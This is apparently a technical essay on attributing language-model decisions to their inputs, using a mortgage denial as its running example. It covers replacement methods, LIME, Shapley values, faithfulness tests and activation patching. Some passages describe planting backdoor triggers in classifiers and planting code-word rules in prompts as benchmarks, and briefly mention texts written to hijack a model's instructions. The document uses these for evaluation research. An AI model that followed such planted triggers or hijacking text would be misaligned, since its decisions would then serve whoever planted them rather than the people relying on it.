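To advise an applicant on what to change, the analyst can look for the smallest set of changes that reverses the verdict. This is easy when the input has few parts. If the mortgage application has four fields (loan-to-value ratio, debt ratio, credit score and name), an exact Shapley calculation takes 2^4 = 16 runs, and those runs already show which combinations of replacements lead to approval. The analyst also has to consider what the applicant can control. An applicant can document an income but can't undo a recent default, so under the first rule the documents alone won't help.

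### Delete, mask or replace

Removing a word from a spreadsheet row or a text leaves a changed input that can itself affect the decision. Deleting "47%" from an application leaves "Debt-to-income ratio:" followed by a blank. The model may treat the blank as a sign that the applicant is hiding something, so the margin could rise even though a high debt ratio counts towards denial. Deleting "not" from "has not defaulted" reverses the meaning of the sentence.

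LIME's altered copies are further from normal text because they lack about half of their words on average. Distance for text is usually measured as cosine distance, which is 1 − √k for a copy that keeps a share k of the words. With σ = 0.25, a copy missing half of its words still has a weight of 0.25. The model probably never saw a loan application with half its words missing in training, so its score for one may be weak evidence of how it treats real applicants.

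Masking replaces a word with a placeholder, which preserves the layout. But models trained to continue text often have no mask token with a learned meaning. Such a model processes "[not given]" as ordinary text, and the placeholder may affect the decision much as a blank would.

Replacing 47% with a realistic value such as 30% keeps the sentence grammatical and doesn't suggest that information is missing. But the new value can contradict the rest of the file. If the application also lists monthly debts of $4,700 and a monthly income of $10,000, a ratio of 30% is wrong, and the inconsistency may affect the model's output. The credit also depends on the value chosen, just as it depends on the baseline in integrated gradients. A ratio of 30% lowered the margin by 1.9 in the earlier example, but 45% might lower it by only 0.2. The analyst can again average over many values.

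Sarpong and Commey distinguish two ways to average over replacements for the removed parts of a file. The marginal version draws replacements from all applicants, while the conditional version draws them only from applicants who match the parts that remain. The two give the same values when the features are independent, but otherwise they can differ substantially.

Suppose a model refuses everyone with a recent default and ignores whether their income is verified. Half of all applicants have both a default and an unverified income, and the other half have neither. For an applicant with both, the average score before anything is known is 0.5. In the conditional version, learning either fact reveals the other and raises the average to 1, so each fact gets a Shapley value of 0.25. In the marginal version, learning only that the income is unverified leaves the average at 0.5, so the default gets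 0.5 and the unverified income gets 0.

Conditional replacement can credit a feature that the model ignores. Marginal replacement avoids this, but it runs the model on applicants who have both a default and a verified income, and no such applicants exist in the data. For an applicant's name, marginal replacement is usually better. A name may correlate with income or credit history, and conditional replacement could credit the name for that correlation even if the model never used the name.

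### Words, fields or sentences

The analyst also has to decide how much text to treat as one part. Tokens are often too small. If a surname splits into two tokens, deleting one leaves a fragment that may be a more unusual input than either the full name or no name. Removing whole words avoids this problem, but "not" and "defaulted" should still be removed together.

Fields are a good unit to remove from a form, because each has a clear meaning and can be replaced with realistic values from other applicants. A hospital's triage note has no fields, so sentences are a sensible unit. Removing larger parts takes fewer runs and produces fewer broken texts, but it can't show which detail in a sentence mattered. For example, a sentence that mentions both chest pain and a normal heart trace might get a credit near zero because the effects of the two facts cancel out.

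Grouping by meaning also helps with repeated facts. If the analyst changes both mentions of the debt ratio together, leave-one-out measures the effect it missed when each mention was changed separately.

### Probability or logit

LIME, as Ribeiro and colleagues describe it, explains a probability or a yes-or-no output. A probability is as poor a target here as it was for gradients. In the table below, replacing the debt ratio lowers the margin by 2 in both applications, but the probability hardly changes in the second.

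| Margin before | Margin after | Probability of "deny" before | After | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | −0.7 | 0.786 | 0.332 | 0.454 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.998 | 0.982 | 0.016 |

The logarithm of the probability of "deny" doesn't fix this, because it also changes by only 0.016 in the second application.

The probability is still informative. In the second application, the model denies the loan with or without the change, and the applicant will care more about that than about the margin. It is best to compute credits from the margin and report separately whether each change reversed the verdict.

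If a provider returns only text, a confident model's margin is hard to measure. In 100 samples of the second application, an analyst would expect 0.25 approvals before the change and 1.8 after it. The first count will most likely be zero, which gives no finite estimate of the margin.

### A loan number with a large credit

Azime, Kanubala and colleagues (2025), in *Accept or Deny?*, applied replacement to language models judging loan applications. They used three data sets of 614 to 1,451 applications each, from Ghana, Germany and the United States. They converted each row into text in several formats, asked ten open models whether the applicant was likely to repay, and compared the probabilities of the allowed answers.

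The attribution experiment used Captum, a software library for explaining models. It replaced the items in an application with values from the test set and measured the effect on the score of a fixed answer. It covered only medium-sized models, because larger ones needed too much computing power and the finance models didn't work with Captum.

Azime and colleagues report that the loan's identification number influenced most decisions on the US data. A loan officer would ignore an entry like "LP002101", which only identifies the file. On the Ghanaian data, they found no feature that mattered consistently across models. They call the attribution results inconclusive and describe them only in an appendix.

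The finding is evidence that changing the identification number changed the models' scores, which shouldn't happen in a sound credit assessment. It doesn't establish that any decision would have changed, because the appendix doesn't include how often replacing the number reversed one. It also doesn't show that the models used the number as a sign of creditworthiness. An identification number is a long, unusual string, so replacing it may alter several tokens, and a model's score can shift slightly after almost any edit.

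The models' poor performance makes the credits harder to interpret. In the default format, without worked examples in the prompt, none of them beat a simple logistic regression, and many gave nearly every applicant the same answer. If income and credit history barely affect a model's answer, the number can be the most influential field even when its own effect is small.

Ribeiro and colleagues had stronger evidence for a similar finding. They used LIME on a classifier that separated messages about atheism from messages about Christianity with 94% accuracy, and found that it relied on words such as "Posting". They then checked the training data, where "Posting" appeared in 22% of the messages and 99% of those were in the atheism class, which would explain why the classifier learned to use the word.

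The loan models had no comparable training on this task. Their training data may have included the US data set, which is public. If so, the number could help a model recall the outcome, but Azime and colleagues didn't test this. An analyst could test it by replacing the real number with invented ones in the same format. If real and invented numbers change the score by similar amounts, the model is probably reacting to the string itself rather than recalling the outcome.

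An irrelevant field can also serve as a control. If swapping identification numbers typically moves the margin by 0.3, then a credit of 0.2 for the applicant's name is too small to distinguish from the effect of an arbitrary edit. The lender's simplest response, though, is to leave the identification number out of the prompt, since no legitimate decision needs it.

### When the model returns only text

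Many commercial models return text without probabilities. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to credit the sentences of a prompt for these models.

One method adapts LIME. It deletes whole sentences from the prompt, asks the model for a new response each time, and scores how closely that response matches a chosen sentence from the original one. It uses up to 1,000 runs per prompt. The paper's own method, ESCI, first collects 20,000 prompts and responses from the model. It trains a small network on them to judge whether a prompt and a response belong together, then uses that network to train a second one to pick out the prompt sentences that matter for a given response sentence. Explaining a new response then requires no further runs of the original model.

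They tested both methods on models that wrote short biographies from lists of facts. Each method's score was how well the new text supported the chosen sentence when the model received only the selected facts, minus how well it supported that sentence when those facts were missing. A higher score is better.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | −0.244 | −0.283 |
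| Matching words in prompt and response | 0.060 | 0.180 |
| The model's own account | 0.066 | 0.289 |
| ESCI | 0.108 | 0.228 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to judge | 0.120 | 0.240 |
| LIME on sentences | 0.131 | 0.250 |

LIME beat ESCI on both models. Rezaee and colleagues write that ESCI outperforms the models' own explanations, but this is true only for Llama, not Gemma. ESCI needs 20,000 initial runs, so it takes fewer total runs than LIME only after about 20 prompts. On this evidence, LIME is more accurate and needs fewer runs for a single disputed decision. If the provider returns probabilities, sentence-level leave-one-out may be enough. It scored 0.123 on Llama and needs only 16 runs for a typical prompt of 15 sentences.

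These results may not carry over to loan decisions. A sentence in a biography usually restates a fact from the prompt, but the verdict "deny" doesn't restate anything in the application. ESCI also represents each sentence by a general-purpose vector, which might barely change when a debt ratio goes from 30% to 47%. Its credits are predictions from past responses, because it doesn't run the original model on altered versions of the application. A lender with text-only access would do better to apply LIME to the fields and record the verdict as 1 or 0, averaging several samples where the verdict varies.

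### Letting the model propose the replacements

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, use the model's own probabilities to decide what could have stood in a token's place. Their credit for a token is

credit = ln( P(response | prompt) / P(response | prompt with this token unknown) )

The denominator averages over every token in the vocabulary, each weighted by how probable the model finds it given the rest of the prompt. Suppose the only plausible debt ratios are 47, 40 and 30, with weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and the probabilities of denial are 0.77, 0.60 and 0.35. The average is

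0.2 × 0.77 + 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.51

and the credit of "47" is ln(0.77 / 0.51) = 0.41. This is a form of conditional replacement, with the model in place of a data set. It gives little weight to replacements that the model finds implausible, so broken texts have little influence.

Like conditional replacement, this method can give too little credit to tokens the model can predict from the rest of the text. Shilpika and colleagues found that most tokens with credits near zero were predictable in this way. If the application lists debts and income separately, the model may be able to infer the ratio, and "47" could get almost no credit however much the debt burden matters. Words that split into several tokens can also get too little credit, because each piece helps the model predict the others. In one prompt, "Question" was a single token and got a high credit, while "Passage" was split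 in two and got a lower one.

The formula uses the probability of one response, so it hides effects on confident decisions, as described above. An analyst could compute the credit for both "deny" and "approve" and take the difference.

The tests used seven prompts, on models with at most 1.7 billion parameters. On six of the models, Shilpika and colleagues compared the method with five others, including LIME and gradient times input, using four measures of how well credits predict the effect of changing or removing tokens. They report that it was better than or close to the others in most cases. The tests are weak support for using the method to explain a loan decision, because there were so few prompts and none asked for a decision about a person.

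The method also needs the model's probabilities for the prompt's tokens, which many commercial interfaces don't provide. It takes a great deal of computing as well. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the model must score about 10 million altered versions of a 100-token prompt. Shilpika and colleagues suggest considering only the most probable replacements in future. For a debt ratio, that would mean trying a few dozen plausible values, which an analyst can already do with ordinary field replacement.

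## Testing whether token credits are faithful

Leave-one-out, LIME, Shapley values and integrated gradients can give different credits for the same refusal. No list of correct credits exists to compare them with, so most tests alter the application and check whether the model responds as the credits suggest.

### Removing and keeping the top tokens

Suppose a model refuses an application with a probability of 0.90, and an attribution method ranks "47" and "668" highest. Without those two tokens, the probability of refusal falls to 0.35. With only those two tokens, it is 0.80. Two common measures compare these results with the original probability:

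comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the top tokens) = 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(top tokens only) = 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10

High comprehensiveness means the refusal depended on the top tokens. Low sufficiency means those tokens were nearly enough to produce the refusal by themselves, so a lower value is better despite the name.

Both results depend on how many tokens count as "top". *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) averages them over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. It also computes comprehensiveness from log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which equal the margin in a two-way decision. The drop in probability from 0.90 to 0.35 becomes a drop of 2.8 in log-odds, from 2.2 to −0.6. Log-odds are more informative for confident refusals.

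A deletion curve avoids choosing a number of tokens. It starts from the full text, removes the tokens one at a time from the highest-ranked to the lowest, and records the probability at each step. An insertion curve starts from an empty text and adds the tokens in the same order. With only four removable tokens, the curves might look like this:

| Tokens removed or added | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
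| Deletion | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Insertion | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

The usual summary is the area under each curve, scaled so that a constant probability of 1 gives an area of 1. Here the areas are 0.46 for deletion, where lower is better, and 0.69 for insertion, where higher is better. The insertion row read from right to left is the deletion curve for the reversed ranking. Deleting the lowest-ranked tokens first would therefore give an area of 0.69, which is a rough comparison for the 0.46.

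### How these measures mislead

Comprehensiveness can be low even when a ranking is correct. If either of two adverse flags is enough for a refusal, a method that ranks one flag first and an irrelevant word second scores 0, because the other flag still triggers the refusal after those two are removed. The measure can also be high for a bad ranking, because removing almost any words may change the model's output. Comparing the result with the removal of random tokens helps to separate this general disruption from the effect of removing words that mattered to the decision.

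Sufficiency has the opposite problem with the two flags. An explanation that names only one of them gets a perfect score of 0, since that flag alone produces the refusal, but it leaves out half of what the applicant has to fix. A model may also refuse an application just because it is nearly empty. In the table above, the empty text has a refusal probability of 0.25, and adding the two top tokens raises it by 0.55, to 0.80. If the empty text already had a probability of 0.78, the same 0.80 would be almost no evidence for those tokens.

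Deletion and insertion curves depend only on how the credits rank the tokens, so credits of 5.0 and 0.1 give the same curves as 1.1 and 1.0. This can penalize methods that spread credit over many tokens, since a little noise is enough to swap the ranks of two tokens with similar credits.

A more basic difficulty is that these tests can be circular. Leave-one-out computes its credits by removing tokens, so a test that removes tokens repeats much of the same calculation. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, acknowledge this problem for Value Zeroing, a method that sets a token's internal representation to zero and measures the effect. They expect Value Zeroing to be the theoretical upper bound on deletion and insertion tests that track the change in probability. For a more robust comparison, they instead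 counted how often the verdict flipped, which they note may weaken Value Zeroing's advantage. In the deletion test, Value Zeroing still ranked first on average on Llama-3.1-8B and second on Mistral-7B.

A test of token credits is less circular if it removes words in a different way from the method that computed the credits. Delaunay computed credits by deleting words, then tested the credits both by deleting words and by replacing words with "[MASK]". On a set of sentence pairs, KernelSHAP's average comprehensiveness was 0.658 with deletion and 0.584 with masking. KernelSHAP scored higher than leave-one-out in both tests, so that part of the ranking didn't depend on using the same kind of removal to compute and test the credits.

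Altered texts are also unlike the texts that a model normally receives. Researchers can make them familiar by retraining the model on them, but *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) explains that the test then examines a different model. The problem is smaller for a model whose original training already included missing tokens, such as the one that Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) built in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*.

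### Controlling how much text remains

Some newer measures use the size of the credits as well as their order. In 2024, Zhao and Shan introduced two such measures, Soft-NS for sufficiency and Soft-NC for comprehensiveness. The sufficiency test works as follows:

1. Scale the credits so that they lie between 0 and 1.
2. Keep each token's embedding with a probability equal to its credit, and otherwise set it to zero.
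3. Measure how far the model's output probabilities move from the original ones.
4. Compare this distance with the distance after setting every embedding to zero.

A score of 1 means that the model gives its original output on the randomly thinned text. The comprehensiveness test keeps each token with a probability of one minus its credit, so it mostly removes tokens with high credits.

Huang and Chan found a flaw in this procedure. A method that gives an average credit of 0.4 keeps about 80 words of a 200-word text, and a method with an average of 0.1 keeps about 20. The first method will probably get a better sufficiency score even if its credits are worthless, simply because the model can read more of the text. Their results for film reviews with Llama show the effect:

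| Method | Average words kept | Uncorrected sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random credits | 80 | 0.132 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Attention, last layer | 17 | 0.052 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |

Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, multiplies the information an attention head could copy from each token by the gradient of the answer's logit and by a softened attention weight. It sets negative results to zero, so it can't identify tokens that count against a refusal.

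Huang and Chan's correction raises every credit to the same power, α, chosen so that the average credit reaches a fixed target. For example, credits of 0.81, 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01 average 0.29. With α = 0.5 they become 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, which average 0.45. The order stays the same, and any other method adjusted to 0.45 keeps the same expected share of the text. They repeated the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and used the area under the resulting curve as the score.

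After the correction, random credits fell from second place to last on the same film reviews. Attention and Value Zeroing rose from the bottom two places to the top two, and Grad-ELLM lost first place. The uncorrected ranking had mostly measured how much text each method kept.

The corrected tests still don't produce a clear winner. Across five data sets and two models, no method was consistently best on sufficiency. Grad-ELLM had the best average comprehensiveness on both models, but on one model its lead comes entirely from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages. Without BoolQ, both attention and Value Zeroing score higher. On the other model, Grad-ELLM beats the next method by only 0.520 to 0.517. Huang and Chan also tuned the number of layers Grad-ELLM uses for each data set and model, choosing the number that gave the best results on these measures. That favours their method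 over any competitor they ran with default settings.

Random credits sometimes score better than attribution methods. They had the highest comprehensiveness on one set of short film reviews, and in a test with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model they beat three gradient-based methods on sufficiency for the longer reviews. Huang and Chan add that most methods beat random credits only when the text keeps more than about half of its words. They can't tell whether the models need that much context or whether the methods rank the top words badly. For a mortgage application, this is a reason to test an explanation by replacing a few facts in an otherwise complete file, and to put less weight on tests that leave only fragments of it.

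### Tests with a known answer

If researchers already know which part of the input caused a decision, they can check whether an attribution method finds it. Yang and colleagues create such cases by putting backdoors in image classifiers. They retrain a classifier on altered photographs until a small pattern, the trigger, controls its prediction. A faithful attribution method should then identify the trigger as the cause.

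Yang and colleagues judge tests by four criteria: the test should leave the model unchanged, use inputs of the usual kind, have a correct answer to compare with, and give a score that responds to errors. They give the backdoor test 3.5 out of 4 and tests that alter the input 2 to 2.5. These ratings are debatable, since the researchers chose the criteria to suit the purpose and rated their own test. The backdoor test provides a known cause but requires retraining the model, so it is better evidence about the attribution method than about the model a lender actually uses.

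An analyst can plant a cause in a language model without retraining it by writing a rule into the instructions. For example, the instructions could require a refusal whenever the file contains the word "velvet". If the model approves the file without that word and refuses it with the word, a faithful method has to give "velvet" most of the credit. Delaunay used this idea in an audit of language models built to make decisions.

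### An audit of single-pass decision models

Delaunay's audit covers "System 1" models, which return a probability for each permitted answer after a single pass and write no text. TypeSafe AI released the first, Jev, in September 2026. Delaunay, an independent researcher and the preprint's only author, tested five open models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. Each explanation used up to 512 altered texts and took 1.3 to 3.2 seconds on the faster models.

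One part of the audit used 300 synthetic emergency-department notes, divided equally between immediate, urgent and non-urgent cases. Each note contained one or two sentences with clinical signs, such as very low blood pressure, that determined the correct category, along with neutral sentences about the patient. A third of the notes also had an alarming sentence with no diagnostic value, for example that the family was extremely worried.

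The table below shows results for the smallest model, Tev1-0.8B, which was asked whether the patient needed immediate care. The last column shows the share of each method's top words that came from the sentences with clinical signs, counting only notes that the model judged correctly.

| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Top words from clinical signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.382 | 0.013 | 56.1% |
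| LIME | 0.455 | −0.096 | 52.0% |
| KernelSHAP, probability | 0.422 | −0.108 | 48.7% |
| KernelSHAP, logit | 0.445 | −0.124 | 48.6% |
| Random credits | 0.052 | 0.366 | 33.5% |

All four methods did far better than random credits on the removal tests. Negative sufficiency means that the model was more confident with only the top words than with the whole note, presumably because the neutral sentences made it less certain. Only 12% to 19% of the methods' top words came from the alarming sentences, compared with 25% for random credits.

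Leave-one-out did worst of the four methods on the removal tests and best at picking words from the clinical signs. The last column partly measures plausibility, because it rests on the assumption that the model used the signs a clinician would use. One note describes a patient who has been seizing for over five minutes, with cold, clammy skin and a blood pressure of 68/40. KernelSHAP gave "seizing" a credit of 0.27 and "emergency" 0.22. "Emergency" comes from the phrase "presents to the emergency department", which doesn't indicate how ill the patient is. The model may really have reacted to that word, even though a clinician would call the credit a mistake.

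The planted rules avoid this ambiguity. Delaunay wrote 86 cases in which the instructions required the model to classify a routine note as immediate if it contained certain code words, such as "velvet" or "cobalt". The smallest model followed only 34% of the rules, while the others followed 88% to 97%. Delaunay then ran the attribution methods on four of the models, using only cases where the model had followed the rule. The table shows how many of the code words each method ranked at the top.

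| Rule | Leave-one-out | LIME | KernelSHAP, probability | KernelSHAP, logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One code word | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Either of two words | 71% | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| Any of three words | 64% | 57% | 100% | 100% |
| Both of two words | 100% | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| One word, plus an inactive decoy | 96% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Every method scored 100% on a further group, which had the code word in capital letters. Leave-one-out performs poorly when several words are each sufficient, as expected from the two-flag example. It doesn't fail completely, because removing one of two sufficient words still lowers the probability slightly.

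Shapley values find the right words but, as with the two flags, can't show how they combine. Delaunay therefore also measured interactions between pairs of words:

interaction = f(both) − f(first only) − f(second only) + f(neither)

If either word is enough, the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. If the rule requires both, it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. The sign shows whether an applicant has to clear both flags or just one. In a real text, the interaction also depends on which other words are present, so the method averages it over many combinations of them.

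The results depended heavily on whether the target was the probability or the logit. For rules with two sufficient words, the method found the right pair with the right sign in 82.1% of cases using probabilities and 100% using logits. With three sufficient words, it did so in 57.1% of cases using probabilities and 89.3% using logits. When the third word is present, the model is already almost certain, so the other two barely change the probability, but they still change the logit. For rules that required both words, probabilities did better (100% against 92%) because the logit magnifies tiny differences between probabilities close to 0.

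These results support using the margin to explain a confident refusal, but they are less convincing as a general ranking of methods. Each either-or result rests on only 28 evaluations, out of up to 128 possible for the two-word rule (16 cases, two question formats and four models). Code words are also much easier to find than real causes. When Delaunay applied the methods to texts written to hijack a model's instructions, only 33% of leave-one-out's top words were on a list of typical attack words, compared with 23% for KernelSHAP with logits and 9% with probabilities. KernelSHAP with logits also had significantly higher comprehensiveness than the probability version when Delaunay measured it in log-odds, but not in probabilities. Measuring in log-odds favours the version that already works in log-odds.

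The audit found two other problems that could make an explanation misleading. First, the models return a "confidence" number that measures only how concentrated the probabilities are, so using it as the attribution target would explain something other than the decision. For example, probabilities of 0.896, 0.061 and 0.043 give a confidence of 0.632. Second, asking another question in the same request can change the answers. Doing so flipped 11.7% of the yes-or-no answers on Tev1-0.8B, but almost none on Tev1-4B. An analyst should therefore reproduce the original request exactly, including any other questions.

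### Randomised weights and disagreement between methods

An older test changes the model instead of the input. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones and checked whether the explanations changed. Some widely used methods gave nearly the same explanation either way, so their output couldn't have depended much on what the classifier had learned. The researchers got similar results with classifiers trained on random labels.

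The same failure could occur with text. Gradient times input multiplies by each token's embedding, so a token with an unusually long embedding vector might get a large credit regardless of what the later layers compute. Randomising those layers and repeating the calculation would reveal this. If "47" still ranks first after randomisation has erased what those layers learned about lending, its rank in the real model is poor evidence that the debt ratio mattered. Passing the test is only weak evidence that a method is faithful, because its credits can depend on the trained weights and still misrepresent what the model computes with them.

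In 2022, Krishna and colleagues found that different methods often gave conflicting explanations of the same prediction, and that practitioners had no principled way to choose between them. Later tests on language models haven't settled which method to choose. LTP led most of the comparisons by Jantsch and colleagues, but Huang and Chan found no consistent winner on sufficiency, and Delaunay's ranking depended on whether the score came from removal or from clinical signs.

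Some of this disagreement is harmless, such as that between leave-one-out and Shapley values on the two flags. Disagreement matters more between results that should measure the same thing, such as two runs of KernelSHAP. On ten inputs, Delaunay compared rankings from 512 altered texts with rankings from 1,024. The correlations were only 0.81 to 0.86 for KernelSHAP and about 0.79 for LIME, so two facts with similar credits could easily swap ranks between runs.

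Token credits can be unfaithful even when different methods agree on them. For example, integrated gradients and Shapley values use the same kind of baseline comparison, so a badly chosen baseline can distort the credits from both in the same way.

### What credits cannot predict

Even exactly correct credits have limits. An applicant with a debt ratio of 47% may see a positive credit for it and conclude that lowering the ratio a little would help. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, proved that this inference can be no better than random guessing.

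The result applies to methods that are both complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its credits sum to the change from the baseline score. It is linear if the credits it gives a sum of models equal the sum of the credits it gives each model. The theorem also requires a class of models flexible enough to bend between the baseline and the applicant, and *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* notes that neural networks easily meet this condition.

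Two invented lenders show why the theorem holds. Both calculate the margin by adding a separate contribution from each fact. At the first lender, the debt ratio's contribution rises steadily from 0 at 30% to 1.3 at 47%. At the second, it rises from 0 at 30% to 1.6 at 41%, then falls to 1.3 at 47%. With a baseline of 30%, completeness and linearity require a credit of 1.3 for the debt ratio at both lenders.

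| Debt ratio | First lender | Second lender |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (baseline) | 0 | 0 |
| 45% | 1.15 | 1.40 |
| 47% (applicant) | 1.30 | 1.30 |

Reducing the ratio from 47% to 45% lowers the margin by 0.15 at the first lender and raises it by 0.10 at the second. Anyone who sees only the credits has to give both applicants the same advice, which will be wrong for one of them. Choosing the advice at random doesn't help, because a rule that is right 70% of the time for the first lender is right only 30% for the second. The general proof uses the same idea, that a flexible model can change its behaviour near the applicant while an adjustment elsewhere keeps the credits the same.

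Bilodeau and colleagues also report experiments in which the problem appears with neural networks on real data, so it isn't limited to artificial examples. A defender of these methods could still argue that few real credit models behave like the second lender's. The theorem concerns what the credits can guarantee, and they may still be a useful guide if a model is close to linear.

One could also defend the credits as comparisons between the applicant and the baseline, not predictions of small changes. For both lenders, they correctly give the 1.3 drop in the margin from moving all the way to 30%. That defence is mathematically fair, but it doesn't help an applicant who can reduce the ratio only to 45%. Even for the full move, the credits are accurate only because these lenders add up separate contributions. With the two flags, each credit is 0.5, but clearing one flag changes nothing.

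An analyst can still find the answer in ways the theorem doesn't rule out. The plain gradient at 47% has a different sign for the two lenders, so it would correctly predict the direction in which a sufficiently small change moves each lender's output. Running the model again with a ratio of 45% shows the effect of that specific change. Bilodeau and colleagues prove more generally that brute-force testing of altered inputs can outperform SHAP and integrated gradients.

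In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue that when facts carry nearly the same information, such as a debt ratio and the monthly debts used to calculate it, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. They argue that the relative order of such facts amounts to a coin flip. They checked 305 theorems with Lean, a program that verifies proofs, which makes errors in the logic unlikely but can't show that their definitions fit a particular credit decision. Their remedy is to average SHAP values over an ensemble. If the ensemble consists of separately trained models, the average poorly describes the one model that refused the loan. For a single application, grouping the related facts and giving them one credit is simpler.

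A model's owner can also manipulate attributions, so credits supplied by the owner alone shouldn't settle a dispute.

### A minimum set of checks for one decision

Published test results are averages over many inputs, but the analyst has to defend an explanation of a single refusal. For the mortgage application, the credits relative to the neutral applicant were 1.3 for the debt ratio, 0.7 for the loan-to-value ratio, 0.3 for the credit score and −0.1 for the name. These credits imply that the debt ratio and loan-to-value ratio matter most.

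The analyst tests this by replacing both ratios with the neutral applicant's values and running the model again. Suppose the margin falls from 1.3 to −0.6, which reverses the refusal. The four fields form six pairs, so the analyst can also try the other five. If none of them lowers the margin as much, the top two facts pass the test. If replacing the loan-to-value ratio and credit score lowers it further, to −0.8, the ranking is wrong for this pair of changes, probably because the facts interact.

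A random ranking would pick the most influential of six pairs one time in six, so passing this test is weak evidence that the method works in general. It is much stronger evidence about this application, because the analyst has measured the effect of the two facts directly.

| Check | What a failure would show |
|---|---|
| Repeat any method that uses random samples | The ranking is partly noise |
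| Replace the top facts and compare with other sets of the same size | The credits missed a more influential set of facts |
| Put only the top facts into the neutral application | The refusal also needed something the explanation leaves out |
| Repeat the test with other realistic replacement values | The result depends on the values chosen |
| Plant a rule with a known trigger in the same form | The method can miss a clear cause in this model and format |
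| Randomise the model's later layers and recompute the credits | The credits don't depend on what those layers learned |
| Make the exact change that the explanation recommends | The credits don't support that advice |

The planted rule should include a case with two sufficient triggers, since a test with a single trigger is too easy to separate good methods from bad ones. All the checks except randomising the layers work without access to the model's weights. An exact Shapley calculation on the four fields, with the neutral applicant's values as replacements, takes 16 runs. Those runs also cover the comparison of pairs, the test with only the top facts, and any advice to change a field to its neutral value.

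## Testing whether what a lens shows played a part in the decision

For the mortgage denial, a lens might show "risk" near the top of the ranking at layer 14 and "deny" ahead from layer 18. To test whether what either reading shows played a part in the denial, the analyst has to alter the vectors themselves and measure how the margin changes.

### Present in the reading but not used

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* contains an example of why such testing is necessary. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 passages in a language the text never named, such as Spanish, and set four kinds of task: name the language, answer a question that depended on it (such as naming a famous author who wrote in it), continue the passage, or say whether the passage switched languages partway through. The Jacobian lens showed the language's name about equally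 often in all four.

The researchers then exchanged the lens directions for "Spanish" and "French" inside the model. The model now named French as the passage's language and Victor Hugo, instead of García Márquez, as a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected an inserted French sentence. Across eight passages, the language and author answers followed the exchange on nearly every trial, while performance on the other two tasks hardly changed. Continuing a Spanish text requires information about its language, so the model must have used some other representation of it. An analyst who saw only the lens readings couldn't have told which tasks used the representation the lens showed.

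A lens can also fail to show something the model uses. When the model continued a text with a fixed line width, it broke the lines at about the right column, although the lens showed almost no numbers. Numbers appeared in the lens only when a question required the line length. Similarly, the debt ratio may have decided a mortgage application even if "debt" never appears in the readings.

### Patching between two applications

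To apply activation patching to the mortgage denial, the analyst does the following:

1. Write a matched application that differs in one fact and gets the other verdict, for example one with a debt ratio of 28% instead of 47%.
2. Run the model on both applications and save the vectors.
3. Run the matched application again, but replace its vector at one layer and position with the vector from the refused application.
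4. Let the remaining layers run normally and record the margin.

Suppose the refused application has a margin of 1.3 and the matched one has a margin of −0.7. With the refused application's layer 18 vector inserted at the final colon, the matched run's margin rises to 0.9. The recovery score expresses this rise as a share of the whole difference between the two applications:

recovery = (patched margin − matched margin) / (original margin − matched margin)

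recovery = (0.9 + 0.7) / (1.3 + 0.7) = 0.8

A score of 0 means that the patch had no effect, and a score of 1 means that it reproduced the full difference. Repeating the patch at other layers and positions gives a map of where the difference was. For a model with 32 layers, it might look like this:

| Vector replaced after | At the debt ratio | At the final colon |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 4 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
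| Layer 12 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Layer 18 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Layer 32 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The high scores in the first and last rows are nearly guaranteed. The two texts differ only in the debt ratio, so in the early layers nearly all of the difference is at that position. The model computes its verdict from the last vector at the colon, so replacing that vector always gives a score of 1. The rows in between are more informative because they show where the effect moves from the debt ratio to the colon.

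The score of 0.8 shows that the vector at layer 18 carried most of the difference between the two applications. It doesn't confirm the lens reading of "deny", because the patch moved the entire vector. To test the reading, the analyst can move only the part of the vector that lies along the direction for "deny" minus "approve". If that alone gives a score of 0.75, the reading describes most of what affected the decision. If it gives 0.1, the vector carried the difference mostly in another form, perhaps as information about heavy debt, and later layers turned it into a denial.

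Patching is worth doing in both directions, because a head's output can be enough to cause a refusal without being necessary for it. Suppose two attention heads each carry the debt ratio to the colon, and either is enough for a refusal. Inserting one head's output into the approved run produces a refusal, but replacing it in the refused run changes nothing because the other head still carries the ratio.

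### Ablation and steering

Ablation needs only one application, because it removes something from a run without bringing in a replacement from another. To remove a direction v of length 1 from a vector h, the analyst subtracts the part of h that lies along it:

h_new = h − (h · v) v

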